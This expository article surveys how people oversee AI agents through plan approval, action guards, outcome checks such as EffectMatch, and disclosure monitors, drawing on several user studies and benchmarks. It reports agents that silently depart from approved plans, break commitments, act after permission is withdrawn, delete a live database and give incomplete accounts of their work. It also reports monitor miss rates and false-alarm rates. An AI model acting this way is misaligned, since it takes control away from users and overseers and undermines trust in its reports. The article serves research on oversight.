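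| LLMCompiler | Between rounds, if results go back to the planner | The results of the last round | Whether to buy the ticket, if the new graph names one | Only if the last round included a purchase |
| Plan-and-Act | After each new plan | Every page opened so far | Early on, the ticket; later, whether to buy it | Possibly, because earlier actions have run |
| Enforced program | Before the program starts | The request and the code | Every answer a model will give during the run | No |
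| Enforced program | At an extra line before the booking call | The fares, their conditions and the model's answers | Whether to buy the chosen ticket | No |
| Role pipeline | Between planner and executor | Whatever the researcher reported | Whether to buy the named ticket or another in the report | No, if the researcher's tools only read |

As with the ReWOO plan, the useful place to pause is between choosing a ticket and booking it. In ReWOO, LLMCompiler's first round and the enforced program, the executor does both steps, so there is no handoff between components at that point and a developer has to add the pause. The role pipeline does have a handoff there, but the user can judge only what the researcher passed on.

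At an early pause, the user can still rule out unwanted actions or high prices. The timing is also convenient, because the user has just typed the request and is probably still at the screen, but may have left by the time the agent is ready to book.

Even a well-placed pause depends on the person using it well. In their review of AI agents, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) warn against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control. Several studies have looked at what people do when an agent stops for them.

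### 248 people and six everyday tasks

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, the largest of these studies, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) compared involving people in planning with involving them in execution. They recruited 347 people online and kept 248 after attention checks and other exclusions. Each participant worked through six tasks with an agent that wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a long-superseded OpenAI model.

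The experiment had four conditions, with 60 to 64 people in each. In one, participants could add, delete, rewrite or split the steps of the plan before execution. In another, they could check each tool call before it ran and approve it, comment on it or replace it. The third condition allowed both, and the fourth allowed neither. The table gives the percentage of runs with a correct result.

| Task | Plan supplied | No involvement | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
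|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Pay a credit card | Flawed | 78 | 72 | 66 | 75 |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 44 | 42 | 36 | 52 |
| Change alarms | Correct | 95 | 89 | 75 | 82 |
| Book return flights | Correct | 98 | 91 | 92 | 90 |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 6 | 23 | 3 | 22 |
| Average | | 54 | 53 | 47 | 56 |

The averages do not differ significantly, but the results on some individual tasks do. In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both trades in one step, and the executor made exactly one tool call per step, so it never made the second trade. Participants who could edit the plan could fix this by splitting the step, and the tutorial had explained the one-call rule. But the plan looked complete because it listed both trades, and only 10% to 13% of runs ended correctly.

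Editing also damaged good plans. In the study by He and colleagues, the average plan grade on a scale of 1 to 5 fell from 3.8 without editing to 3.6 or 3.7 with it. Part of that fall was inevitable, because a plan that starts with a 5 can only stay the same or get worse. But success also fell, from 95% to 75%, when participants could edit the plan for the alarms but not check the execution.

In the Japan task, the plan included a step to ask the user to select a route, but the executor made the choice itself. It selected route 1, although only route 2 matched the request, and the hotel booking followed from that choice. Checking each call raised success from 6% to 23%, but most participants with a chance to stop the error still ended up with a wrong result.

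The flight task has the same structure as the Lisbon example. Its plan included the step "select a suitable outbound flight", but no tool call corresponded to that step. The chosen flight appeared only in the booking call, along with a seat class the user had never mentioned. A person could have judged both choices by checking the booking call, but not by reading the plan. The agent got this task right 98% of the time on its own, so there were few errors to catch.

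Across the experiment, 235 of the 717 runs with a top-graded plan still ended wrongly. In 49% of these failures, a tool call contained a wrong value, such as the wrong route. In another 48%, the model failed to produce a valid call. Approving a plan does not prevent either problem. He and colleagues suggest showing the predicted tool call beside each step of the plan, or simulating the whole run so that the person can see the outcome before deciding whether to step in.

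### Trust in good and flawed plans

He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. An answer counted as calibrated if the participant trusted a top-graded plan or distrusted a lower-graded one. About half the answers were calibrated in every condition, so neither form of involvement improved calibration overall.

The figures for individual tasks suggest why. Participants who could not edit the plans trusted 87% of the correct ones and 87% of the flawed ones. These readers would score zero on the measure of verifier gain that Lu and colleagues use for AI verifiers, because a plan they trusted was no more likely to be correct than one nobody had read.

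This is a little harsh on the participants, because the grades describe the plan and not the result. The credit-card plan was graded as flawed, but the agent produced the right result 78% of the time without help, so trusting it was not unreasonable. Participants who trusted the Japan plan counted as calibrated even though most runs failed. The clearest test is the currency task, where 80% to 89% of these participants trusted a plan that never worked.

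Participants who edited plans also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and those who checked the execution reported more effort. Both groups were less confident in the stage they had worked on. This lower confidence did not make their trust more accurate, though it might have helped, given how readily people trusted bad plans.

### Which findings depend on GPT-3.5

The success rates depend heavily on the model. Current models produce far fewer invalid tool calls, and a newer agent would probably have chosen the matching route to Japan. The lost currency trade depended on the executor's limit of one call per step. With a better agent, people would have fewer mistakes to catch, so the harm from unnecessary edits would matter relatively more.

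The findings about people depend less on GPT-3.5. Its plans were tidy and covered most of the request, which readers took as a sign of quality. Newer models write plans that are at least as convincing, though more of them are correct. Reading and editing these plans presumably still takes effort.

The study's design also limits its findings. All three tasks that people had rated as riskier came with flawed plans, and all three safer tasks came with correct ones, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of risk from that of plan quality. Participants were also doing tasks for an imaginary user, for a bonus of five pence per good plan or correct result, so people spending their own money might read more carefully than they did.

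Every task in the experiment had a right answer, so participants were checking for errors rather than expressing preferences. A user who says whether a voucher is acceptable cannot be wrong in the same way. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people check for errors than about how they make decisions.

### How developers read plans

Software developers have more at stake and more expertise, but many also read plans quickly. In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten practitioners who used coding agents. Six said they skimmed plan reviews, limited the time they spent on them or simply passed through them. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the change later or expected to inspect the result.

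Skimming a plan can be a sensible use of time. One interviewee spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. Skimming can also lose time. Another interviewee estimated that reading a skipped section would have saved 30 minutes during deployment. A third said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". An agent that replans constantly and asks for twenty approvals would encourage this habit.

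Some interviewees relied on the plan much more. One barely reviewed finished code because they had already seen it in the plan. That is risky, since an agent can explain the requirements correctly and then leave them out, as another interviewee saw. Reading the plan carefully also can't catch every omission. One plan overlooked a network restriction documented only in another team's wiki, and nothing in the plan revealed the gap.

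Felder and colleagues designed Waypoint, a code editor extension, to direct developers' attention to the parts of a plan that need it. The agent labels each important assumption by what supports it: something it saw in the code, a named outside source, a test it will run later, or nothing. It also lists the alternatives it rejected and ends each phase with checks. Waypoint collapses the technical detail. The developer can comment on any passage, reject an assumption, edit the text or add a check, then send the plan back for revision. Assumptions stand unless the developer rejects them, because compulsory confirmations might lead developers back to pressing Enter out of habit.

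Before showing the plan, the agent rereads its draft for unstated assumptions. This could make an early pause much more useful for the Lisbon flight. If the agent recognised that it was assuming "refundable means refundable in cash" and listed this in the plan as an unsupported assumption, the person could check it before the search.

### Sixteen developers with and without Waypoint

Felder and colleagues tested Waypoint with 16 developers. Each planned two features for Karakeep, an open-source bookmark manager that none of them had worked on, using Waypoint for one and the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex for the other. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, so these results are much closer to current practice than those for GPT-3.5.

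| Measure | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time for review and revision | 8.2 min | 18.0 min |
| Revision rounds started by developers | 21 | 21 |
| Comments and requests, total | 54 | 83 |
| … about tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| … about required behaviour | 7 | 15 |
| … about implementation choices | 7 | 6 |
| … about the plan's presentation | 12 | 7 |
| Sense of control (out of 5) | 3.25 | 4.13 |
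| Willing to let the agent run the plan (out of 5) | 3.38 | 3.88 |

With Waypoint, developers spent more than twice as long on the plan and asked for more changes of substance. For example, one asked for deleted bookmarks to stay in the trash for 30 days, with the days remaining displayed. The feature request had left both decisions open. Developers still reviewed selectively, and in seven of the 32 sessions the developer made no comments or requests.

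The developers became more willing to authorise the plan, but it is less clear that they understood it better. Fifteen of the 16 said that Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do, but their scores on a three-question quiz did not differ significantly between the two conditions. With so few questions and a small sample, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. Still, the result is a reason not to treat people's confidence at a checkpoint as evidence that they understand the plan.

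### What happened to the developers' additions

Agents then implemented all 32 accepted plans without human help. Every implementation passed all the tests of the requested feature, and so did 16 further runs with no plan. However, the tests did not cover everything. One agent passed every test even though it stopped before making the planned changes to the web and mobile apps.

Felder and colleagues traced 51 commitments that developers had added during review and that appeared in the accepted plans. The agents kept 42 of them. They kept 31 of 33 with Waypoint and 11 of 18 with ordinary plan mode.

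Most of the broken commitments in ordinary plan mode concerned tests, final checks or working in small increments. One developer asked the agent to compare the finished work with every requirement, and the agent never did. Another wanted a shared layer for data access, to avoid changing 83 places in the code one by one. The agent built the layer, used it in one place and edited the others separately, across 34 files. Under Waypoint, an agent set the sort order using a method that the accepted plan had explicitly ruled out.

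The difference between the two workflows is large, but it cannot all be attributed to better review. Waypoint also instructed the implementing agent to test each criterion and record the evidence, and these checks after approval may account for much of the gap. The two sets of commitments also differed in content, and all 51 came from only 13 developers. The extra work made implementation slower and more expensive. The average implementation took 21.7 minutes and cost $4.15 with Waypoint, compared with 15.0 minutes and $3.29 without it. Fourteen of the 16 developers said Waypoint made them more confident about large or risky changes, while one would switch to ordinary plan mode for a small bug fix. Matching review effort to the stakes in this way seems right.

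### Cocoa: pausing between steps

Waypoint concentrates human decisions before execution, while Cocoa, a document editor for scientific researchers, spreads them through the run. In *Cocoa*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) describe an agent that proposes a plan as an editable list and assigns each step either to itself or to the user. The user can change these assignments, and the run stops at every step assigned to the user. The user can also run the plan one step at a time, correct a result and change the remaining steps before continuing.

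This offers a solution to the flight problem. A user who assigned "choose a fare" to themselves would get a pause between the search and the booking. They would only need to know that they wanted to make that choice, even if they had not foreseen the voucher. The agent would still have to fetch the fare conditions so that the user could make an informed choice.

Feng and colleagues compared Cocoa with a chat interface in a lab study with 16 researchers, who worked on questions from their own projects. Both versions used the same GPT-4o agent. Participants gave Cocoa a median rating of 4 out of 5 for how easily they could steer it, and gave chat a 3. The two did not differ significantly in ease of use or in the usefulness of the results. In Cocoa, participants edited 28 of the 86 steps they ran and reassigned 15. They spent 15% of the session correcting results or doing steps themselves, while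 in chat they spent 3% asking for corrections.

Several participants ran the plan one step at a time to prevent errors from spreading. For instance, they removed irrelevant papers from a list before the agent summarised it. No one could have made this decision from the plan alone, because the papers were not available yet. Others let the whole plan run and corrected it afterwards, which is reasonable when a mistake only wastes a search.

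In the lab, most participants gave every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity and partly because time was short. When seven of them used Cocoa for a week on real projects, they kept more steps for themselves, including strategic decisions and close reading. One often kept the last step because it concerned the project's main innovation. People may need some practice with an agent before they know which decisions they want to keep.

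The week-long study had only seven volunteers, all from computer science or related fields. The lab study compared Cocoa with chat rather than with a version of Cocoa without pauses, so the benefit could come from other features, such as direct editing. Both studies involved searching for papers, which does nothing irreversible, so neither tested whether people would stop an action like a bad purchase.

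### Magentic-UI: separate approval for risky actions

Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, has one checkpoint for the plan and another for individual actions. Its lead agent writes a plan and gives each step to a specialist in web browsing, code or files (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025, *Magentic-UI*). Nothing runs until the user accepts the plan. If the lead agent decides the plan needs changing, it writes a new one and asks for approval again.

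The second checkpoint, the action guard, operates while the executor carries out the task. Developers label each type of action in advance. Actions that are always irreversible, such as uploading a file, need the user's approval, while actions that are never irreversible, such as scrolling, run immediately. For anything in between, such as clicking a button, a language model determines whether approval is needed. The final click that buys a plane ticket is in this middle group, so the most important pause in the Lisbon example would depend on the model identifying the click as a purchase.

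In one test, Mozannar and colleagues used a language model to simulate the user. Magentic-UI alone completed 30.3% of 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require research and tools. It completed 51.9% with a simulated user who had extra information about each task, although it asked for help in only 10% of tasks. Few real users could help that much, because the extra information included a human-written plan for solving the task, and the simulated user supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks.

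Interviews with 12 people who used the system for about an hour are more informative about where it should pause. Participants ordered a pizza, collected recipes and compared ticket prices for an aquarium at the same time. Half thought it was unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, because the risk was low. Several wanted to approve payments, and some mentioned sending emails or subscribing to something. Three found it excessive to approve a new plan after requesting the change themselves, but two preferred more approvals than were strictly needed. The sample is tiny, but most of these preferences are consistent with pausing before actions that are hard to undo.

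Participants also valued the plan checkpoint, mainly as a place to state preferences. Seven edited a plan before it ran, usually for this reason. Other preferences came up only later. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that one participant did not live in Washington State, which affected the prices it collected. Like the meaning of "refundable", this was a question only the user could answer. The lead agent was instructed to try the other agents before asking the user for help, and an agent that does not notice an assumption has no reason to ask about it. Five participants wanted more clarifying questions when a task was underspecified.

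The action guard let users approve or reject an action, but four participants wanted a third option. In the flight example, a user who can only reject the 360-euro ticket leaves the agent to guess what was wrong with it. Replying "book the 385-euro fare instead" would tell the agent which ticket to buy.

Many participants wanted to let the agent work in the background, and some struggled to work out what it had done when they came back. Those who were watching did not always step in. One noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." An approval request for the 360-euro ticket should therefore make sense to someone who has not followed the search. It should state that any refund comes as a voucher, show the 385-euro alternative and let the user choose either option.

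## Keeping the result tied to what was approved

If a user replies "book the 385-euro fare instead", something still has to make sure the agent books that fare. Users report many cases where an agent agreed to one thing and did another.

### What users report about agents and plans

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from Microsoft and Georgia Tech, uses 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities that discuss AI tools. It counts as a failure any case where an agent carried out delegated work in a way the user did not expect, even if the task succeeded. The researchers sorted these failures into 23 categories and had GPT-5.1 label the posts, which yielded 6,623 failures.

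Of these, 763 (11.5%) were departures from the expected course of the work, the third most common category. The researchers paraphrase one user's complaint as "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else." The category also includes agents that skipped a step nobody had written down, such as testing a fix. Only 35 failures were of the opposite kind, in which an agent kept to its plan after circumstances had changed.

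Mittal and colleagues warn that these shares do not measure how common each failure is. People tend to post about unusual or frustrating experiences, and most of the communities focus on programming or on running models at home. The number of reports in a category also had almost no correlation (0.03) with the number of people in a follow-up survey who had experienced that kind of failure. The laboratory measures of plan adherence are better evidence of how often executors depart from plans, while the posts show that users notice and mind these departures.

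The survey had 73 participants, all experienced users of agents and nearly half of them software engineers. Each read scenarios for five categories, so only 14 to 17 people rated each one. In one scenario about departing from a plan, a developer asks an agent to stop an app from creating two types of notification. The agent proposes a clean-up tool that the developer can run later. Within a few minutes, the agent has run a command that deletes everything in the live database.

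The share of raters who had experienced a failure ranged from 1 in 14, for leaked information, to 15 in 17, for agents that gave in to a user's mistaken opinion. Departures from the plan fell between these extremes. Participants rated two categories as significantly more severe than the rest and three as significantly less severe, and departures from the plan were in neither group. The survey had too few raters to show much more about any single category.

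Across all 23 categories, participants tended to consider the failures they rated as more severe harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between severity and ease of noticing. Many of these ratings were guesses, since participants had experienced the failure in only 187 of 365 cases. Those who had experienced a failure rated it as less severe and easier to notice. That may be partly because people can report only the failures they noticed. If so, surveys will tend to undercount silent replanning.

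Participants who had experienced a failure most often mentioned changing the agent's instructions as a remedy. But an executor can ignore a new instruction just as it can ignore an advisory plan. One participant instead started inspecting every code change before accepting it, without relying on the agent's summary. Software can make similar checks for other kinds of work, provided it has a record of which changes the user approved.

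### Why a record of the approval is not enough

Before agents, the person who approved a change to shared code usually also held the login that carried it out. *Guarded Commits* (2026) points out that an agent may now hold the login while a person reviews the change somewhere else, so the change can go ahead without approval. A log entry saying that a reviewer approved the change does not solve this, because it does not identify which version of the code the reviewer saw or which rules applied at the time. The paper's design therefore compares a structured record of the approval with the pending action just before it runs.

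LangChain and OpenHands, two widely used tools for building agents, do not check again when a tool runs whether the approval rules or the outside situation have changed, according to *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026). LangChain's approval feature matches approvals to waiting tool calls by their position in a list, and OpenHands runs every waiting action once the user confirms. In one set of tests, somebody withdrew permission late in the task. Four of the five models still made the change in all three of their unprotected runs, and the benchmark's own scoring gave these runs full marks.

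### EffectMatch: approving a change to the world

EffectMatch, a system from the Harbin Institute of Technology, ties an approval to the result of an action. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, use the example of an agent that has to mark invoice 4711 as paid. Before the agent acts, the application writes down the approved outcome *A*, a list of every lasting change that the action may make:

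*A* = {invoice 4711: pending → paid}

The application has to write this list from the request and the business rules. If the agent derived the list from its own tool call, it would be checking its own work.

EffectMatch then binds the approval to its source, the current state of the task and the current version of the plan. The approval covers only one execution and lapses if any of these changes, so even declared replanning requires a new approval.

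The action runs in a database transaction, a group of changes that the database can still cancel. EffectMatch records the changes that actually occurred, *E*, and compares them with *A*:

- Exact: the record of changes is complete and *E* = *A*.
- Diverged: the record is complete and *E* ≠ *A*.
- Indeterminate: EffectMatch cannot establish that the record is complete.

Only a result that exactly matches what was approved becomes permanent and lets later steps begin. EffectMatch also saves its decision, so a program that restarts after a crash can't treat a rejected action as successful.

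### Three ways for invoice 4711 to go wrong

Suppose the company blocks the vendor after someone approves the payment but before the agent marks the invoice as paid. The agent's call still has the same invoice and the same new status, so a check that only compares it with the approved call would let it through. EffectMatch compares the current state of the task with the state to which it bound the approval. The vendor's status has changed, so the approval has lapsed and the action never starts. The executor has followed its plan, but the plan and the approval are both out of date.

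In another version, the vendor is still in good standing, but the database adds a notification whenever an invoice changes to "paid". The call succeeds, but *E* contains two changes while *A* contains one. EffectMatch cancels both changes, so the invoice stays pending. An agent that only reread the invoice would have seen the right status and missed the notification.

The agent might also send a payment to an outside service and lose the reply. The payment may or may not have gone through, so EffectMatch records the result as indeterminate. It then blocks any steps that depend on the payment, along with automatic retries, which could pay the vendor twice.

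### How well EffectMatch worked

Zhang and colleagues tested EffectMatch on 12 simulated tasks in shopping, customer support and travel. They wrote the approved outcomes by hand before each task ran, then deliberately introduced errors. They compared EffectMatch with an agent that had no check and one that discarded its work if any tool reported an error. The table shows how many wrong results each one saved, out of 36 runs for each error.

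| Error introduced | No check | Discard after a tool error | EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change left out | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| A change made twice | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| A wrong value, such as a refund that is too high | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| An unrelated field altered | 36 | 36 | 0 |

Repeating a change affected the final state in only 9 of 36 runs. EffectMatch rejected those nine and accepted the other 27. The agent that reacted to tool errors saved all nine wrong results and discarded 12 correct ones. All three arrangements saved every correct result in runs without an introduced error.

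The column of zeros is unsurprising, because a test for equality cannot miss a difference if the approved outcome is right and the record of changes is complete. The more useful findings are that ordinary error handling missed every one of these mistakes and that the comparison did not block good work. Binding each approval to a single execution also mattered, because when Zhang and colleagues removed that binding, the system accepted 45 runs with correct results but approvals from a different execution.

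EffectMatch also ran with live agents, including OpenAI's Codex, on six of the tasks. All 108 live runs, half of them with EffectMatch, reached the right result, so EffectMatch had no wrong results to catch. At first, EffectMatch failed to save three correct results because one agent setup had not triggered the final check. All three saved correctly after a fix.

Another experiment shows the limits of reviewing an action in advance. Zhang and colleagues prepared 38 pairs of cases that looked identical before execution, but one case in each pair had a hidden side effect. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed what was visible and approved 8 of the 38, so it let through 8 harmless cases and would also have let through their harmful twins. A human reviewer with the same information could do no better, since approving a harmless case always means approving its twin. Checking the actual changes can distinguish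 the harmful case from the harmless one in all 38 pairs.

The check added about one millisecond to a typical simulated task, which is negligible next to the time a language model takes to respond.

### What an approved outcome cannot express

The main extra work is writing down the approved outcome. Zhang and colleagues selected only tasks whose requests settled every choice, which would have excluded "Book a refundable fare under 400 euros." EffectMatch would fit the flight task after the search, once the user has approved the 385-euro ticket and the application can write down one booking and one charge.

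Even then, the approval covers only what the application includes in it. If a user approves the 360-euro ticket without knowing about the voucher, and the record gives only the flight and the price, the booking will still match the record.

EffectMatch also compares lasting changes and ignores how the agent produced them. In one test, Zhang and colleagues removed the first change from 90 runs. The final state was still correct in 35 of them, and EffectMatch accepted those 35. Accepting them is sensible if the user cares only about the result. But a promise to test a repair or compare three sources may leave no lasting change, so an agent could break it and still pass. In the Waypoint study, most of the commitments that agents broke in ordinary plan mode were of this kind.

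Finally, EffectMatch can check only the systems connected to it, and it cannot undo changes in a remote system, such as an airline's booking system. If the airline's interface allowed it, EffectMatch could write the booking request itself from the approved outcome, which would stop the executor from substituting another fare. Otherwise, it might detect the wrong ticket only after the purchase, when it could only stop the later steps.

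### Asking about ambiguities and disclosing adjustments

An agent can instead change its approach freely as long as it reports the changes that matter. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this, the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. Ordinary software sorts an agent's log into units, each linking a request to the actions and responses that followed it, with pointers to the original entries. A language model, the monitor, then reads the sorted log and looks for decisions the user should check.

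Sun and colleagues added the tool to Codex, with three reviews at set points:

- The ambiguity review takes place when the agent has read a plan and is about to carry it out. If the plan leaves open a choice that could substantially affect the work, the agent must ask the user before doing anything that depends on the answer.
- The adjustment review takes place before the agent reports back, if a tool has failed or the agent has changed its approach in an important way. The agent compares its work with the plan and works out whether a change needs further testing, disclosure or the user's approval.
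- The result review also takes place before the report. The agent checks whether the evidence supports its conclusions.

Codex conducts these reviews itself. The software makes it look at the evidence before recording a verdict, but Codex still judges which changes are important. An adjustment review at the end of the work also comes too late to stop a purchase.

Sun and colleagues tried the system on five research tasks based on real problems, running Codex once with the reviews and once without. In one task, the agent had to pick the "best-performing" setting for a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. One setting was 70% accurate and found every relevant item, while the other was 80% accurate but found only a third of them. Without the reviews, Codex chose the more accurate setting and explained this afterwards, but with them it asked the user to decide, and the user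 made the same choice.

Another task shows how a disclosure can be true but incomplete. Codex was comparing two search methods when part of the system failed, and it switched to a backup. Without the reviews, it told the user about the backup but not that it generated random numbers differently, which made the comparison unfair. With the reviews, it found the difference, corrected it, ran the test again and told the user.

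In all five cases, Codex disclosed the key problem or asked about it in time only when the reviews were on. But each case was run only once with the reviews and once without, which is closer to a demonstration than a test. Every task also contained a known problem, so the cases cannot show how often the reviews would interrupt a user for no reason.

### How reliably monitors find these decisions

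A larger benchmark by Sun and colleagues measures missed problems and false alarms. The first part removes requirements from a specification, so that the code contains choices the specification no longer mentions. The second changes what the code does without making its existing tests fail. The third uses real sessions with coding agents, cut off just before the user objected to something. For each part, monitors judged 50 cases that needed disclosure and 50 that did not. The table gives the results with the graph, with the share of problems detected followed by the share of false alarms.

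| Monitor | Missing requirements | Changed code | Real sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76% / 22% | 86% / 58% | 94% / 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 84% / 20% | 88% / 22% | 58% / 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 80% / 16% | 76% / 12% | 54% / 16% |

Using the graph instead of the raw material raised detection by 2 to 12 percentage points in all nine comparisons and reduced false alarms in eight. Results were poor on the real sessions, which are the closest to everyday use. GPT-5.6 Luna detected 94% of the problems there, mainly because it raised an alarm in nearly every session. GLM-5.3 was more selective but missed almost half. If one session in ten contained a decision worth disclosing, only about a quarter of GLM-5.3's alarms would be justified. Users who receive mostly false alarms will probably start to ignore them.

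Better access to the evidence would not prevent most of these failures. Sun and colleagues traced the three monitors' failures in the main version of the benchmark, where every case contained a problem, and found that the relevant evidence had usually been in view. It had been in view in every failure from the real sessions. The monitors had read about the decision but had either not identified it as important or not described it fully.

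### Fixing the steps, checking the outcome or disclosing changes

Enforcing a plan controls the steps an agent takes, on the assumption that the right steps lead to the right result. EffectMatch lets the agent choose its steps and checks the result. The reviews in Codex also let the agent choose its steps, but require it to disclose important changes to them.

These approaches expose different kinds of silent replanning. In the table, the user has approved the 385-euro ticket, and the plan's remaining steps are to reread the fare conditions and then book.

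| What the executor does without telling anyone | Enforced steps | Outcome check | Required disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the fare conditions and books the right ticket | Prevent it | Accepts it | Exposes it if the review notices |
| Books the 360-euro ticket | Prevent it only if the booking step names the fare | Stops it, or detects it after the purchase | May expose it, but probably after the purchase |
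| Books the right ticket and also joins a paid loyalty scheme | Prevent a separate call, but not a side effect of the booking | Detects it if the check covers the scheme | Exposes it if the review notices |
| Books the right ticket with a different tool | Prevent it | Accepts it | Exposes it if the review considers it important |

The outcome check fits the second row best. It suits payments, bookings and changes to records, because an application can describe the result exactly. Enforced steps are better when a step matters in itself, such as a safety check that leaves no trace in the result. Disclosure suits research and programming, where nobody can list every acceptable result in advance. A late report is still useful there because people can usually redo the work.

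The database deletion described in the survey shows why the timing of a check matters. An enforced plan without a delete command would have prevented the loss. An outcome check that covered the database could have cancelled the deletion before it became permanent. A review at the end of the work could only have shown the developer why the data was gone.

A designer can combine the three. For the flight, an ambiguity review could prompt a question about vouchers before the search, enforced steps can make the agent open the fare conditions, and an outcome check can verify that it booked the ticket the user chose.
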